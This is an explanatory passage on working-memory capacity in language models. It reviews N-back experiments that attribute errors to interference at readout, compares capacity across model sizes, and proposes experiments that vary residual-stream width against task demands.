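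### Finding an item and using it

Tests of working memory show that access to the whole context doesn't remove every limit. In the N-back task, a person sees a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), researchers gave this task to an early version of ChatGPT and found a limit very similar to the human one. Changing the wording of the instructions didn't remove it.

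Unlike a person, who may forget earlier letters, a transformer still has them in its context. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compares two other explanations for its errors. The model might attend to the wrong letter, or it might attend to the right one but let other letters interfere with its decision. Gong tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

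All the models got worse as *N* increased. In the 2-back task, they typically reported a match for 4% of ordinary non-matches but for 79% of "lures", which were letters that had appeared one place too early or too late to match. When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads usually attended to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses in the 2-back task, and in less than 10% in the 3-back and 4-back tasks.

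The models' internal activations also contained the information needed to reject the lures. In the 2-back task, a simple classifier reading those activations could distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely distinguished them.

Gong tested the two explanations by changing the models' activations and measuring sensitivity (*d*′). *d*′ is 0 at chance and rises as the models get better at distinguishing matches from non-matches.

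| Change to the model | Typical change in sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Making the main heads' attention more focused | +0.05 |
| Removing half of the letter information from every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Removing the same number of random directions | −0.03 |

Removing the other letters' identities worked far better than focusing attention. In the largest model, it raised sensitivity on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38, above the unaltered model's 2.42 on the easier 2-back task. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the poor performance came from similar contents in the same format rather than from general noise in a crowded stream.

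Gong could remove the interference only by knowing in advance which letter was the target, so the intervention isn't a practical way to increase capacity. The newest models tested were from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, and even these models might be able to compare the letters one by one if they reasoned in writing. The experiment is good evidence about where the limit arises in a model that has to answer immediately, but it doesn't show how large the limit is in current systems.

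Other tasks can demand far more of a model. *Instruction Capacity* reports that the best of 20 models, given 500 instructions at once, followed 68% of them, or about 340. But the model doesn't need every instruction at every word, so this figure doesn't measure how many contents fit in a workspace at one time.

### Whether capacity grows with model size

Gong's results suggest that size helps more when the load is light. Qwen2.5-14B had a sensitivity of 4.28 on the 1-back task, compared with a median of 2.57 for all the models. On the 6-back task its sensitivity was 1.15, compared with a median of 0.52. Larger models spread the task over more attention heads, yet they gained more when competing letters were removed. Interference therefore remained important across a 200-fold range of sizes.

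The few measurements of the J-space also don't clearly show that capacity increases with model size. The small open model Ouro-2.6B had roughly the same measured capacity as Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that larger Claude models more often brought a concept into the J-space when told to think about it, but this measures control rather than capacity.

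None of these comparisons isolates the effect of width or sparsity. Larger models usually have more layers and attention heads as well as a wider stream, and developers may train them on different data. Sparsity matters because, in the interference calculation, noise depends on how many contents are active rather than how many the network could represent. A network could therefore learn many more concepts and keep noise low, as long as only a few were active together.

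A small measured capacity could also arise simply because predicting the next word seldom requires many unrelated ideas at the same position. The model can leave other information at earlier positions until a later prediction requires it. In that case, training would not prevent a larger workspace, but it would do little to produce one.

### Testing width and task demands separately

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could train small transformers that differ only in the width of the residual stream (for example, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions). At each width, they would train separate models on tasks that require one, two, four, eight or sixteen intermediate results at the same time.

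In one suitable task, a model would get clues to several hidden numbers and have to say immediately whether any two add up to a certain total. Its upper layers could read only the final position, so the numbers would have to be present there together. Researchers could then replace each hidden number separately and count how many the model used. They should compare models that do equally well when they have to work out only one hidden number. Otherwise, wider models may look better just because they have learned the task more thoroughly.

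The possible causes predict different results.

| Main cause of the limit | Effect of greater width | Effect of training with more simultaneous results |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental overlap in a narrow stream | Capacity grows roughly in proportion to width | Little effect once the stream is full |
| Representations that several tasks share | Little effect | Capacity grows, but learning slows |
| Low demand during training | Little effect | Capacity grows without much cost |
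| Difficulty with binding | Little effect | Capacity grows more for different kinds of content than for similar ones |

More than one cause may operate at once, so the experiment has to vary both width and demand. Ravi and colleagues varied demand in a network of fixed size, while Gong compared models of different sizes on the same task.

Researchers could also train existing language models further on problems that require many results at once. Suppose a short period of this training increased the number of unrelated ideas in a single layer from one or two to eight, without changing the model's width. The original limit would then reflect what the model had needed to do in training, rather than how much its residual stream could hold.
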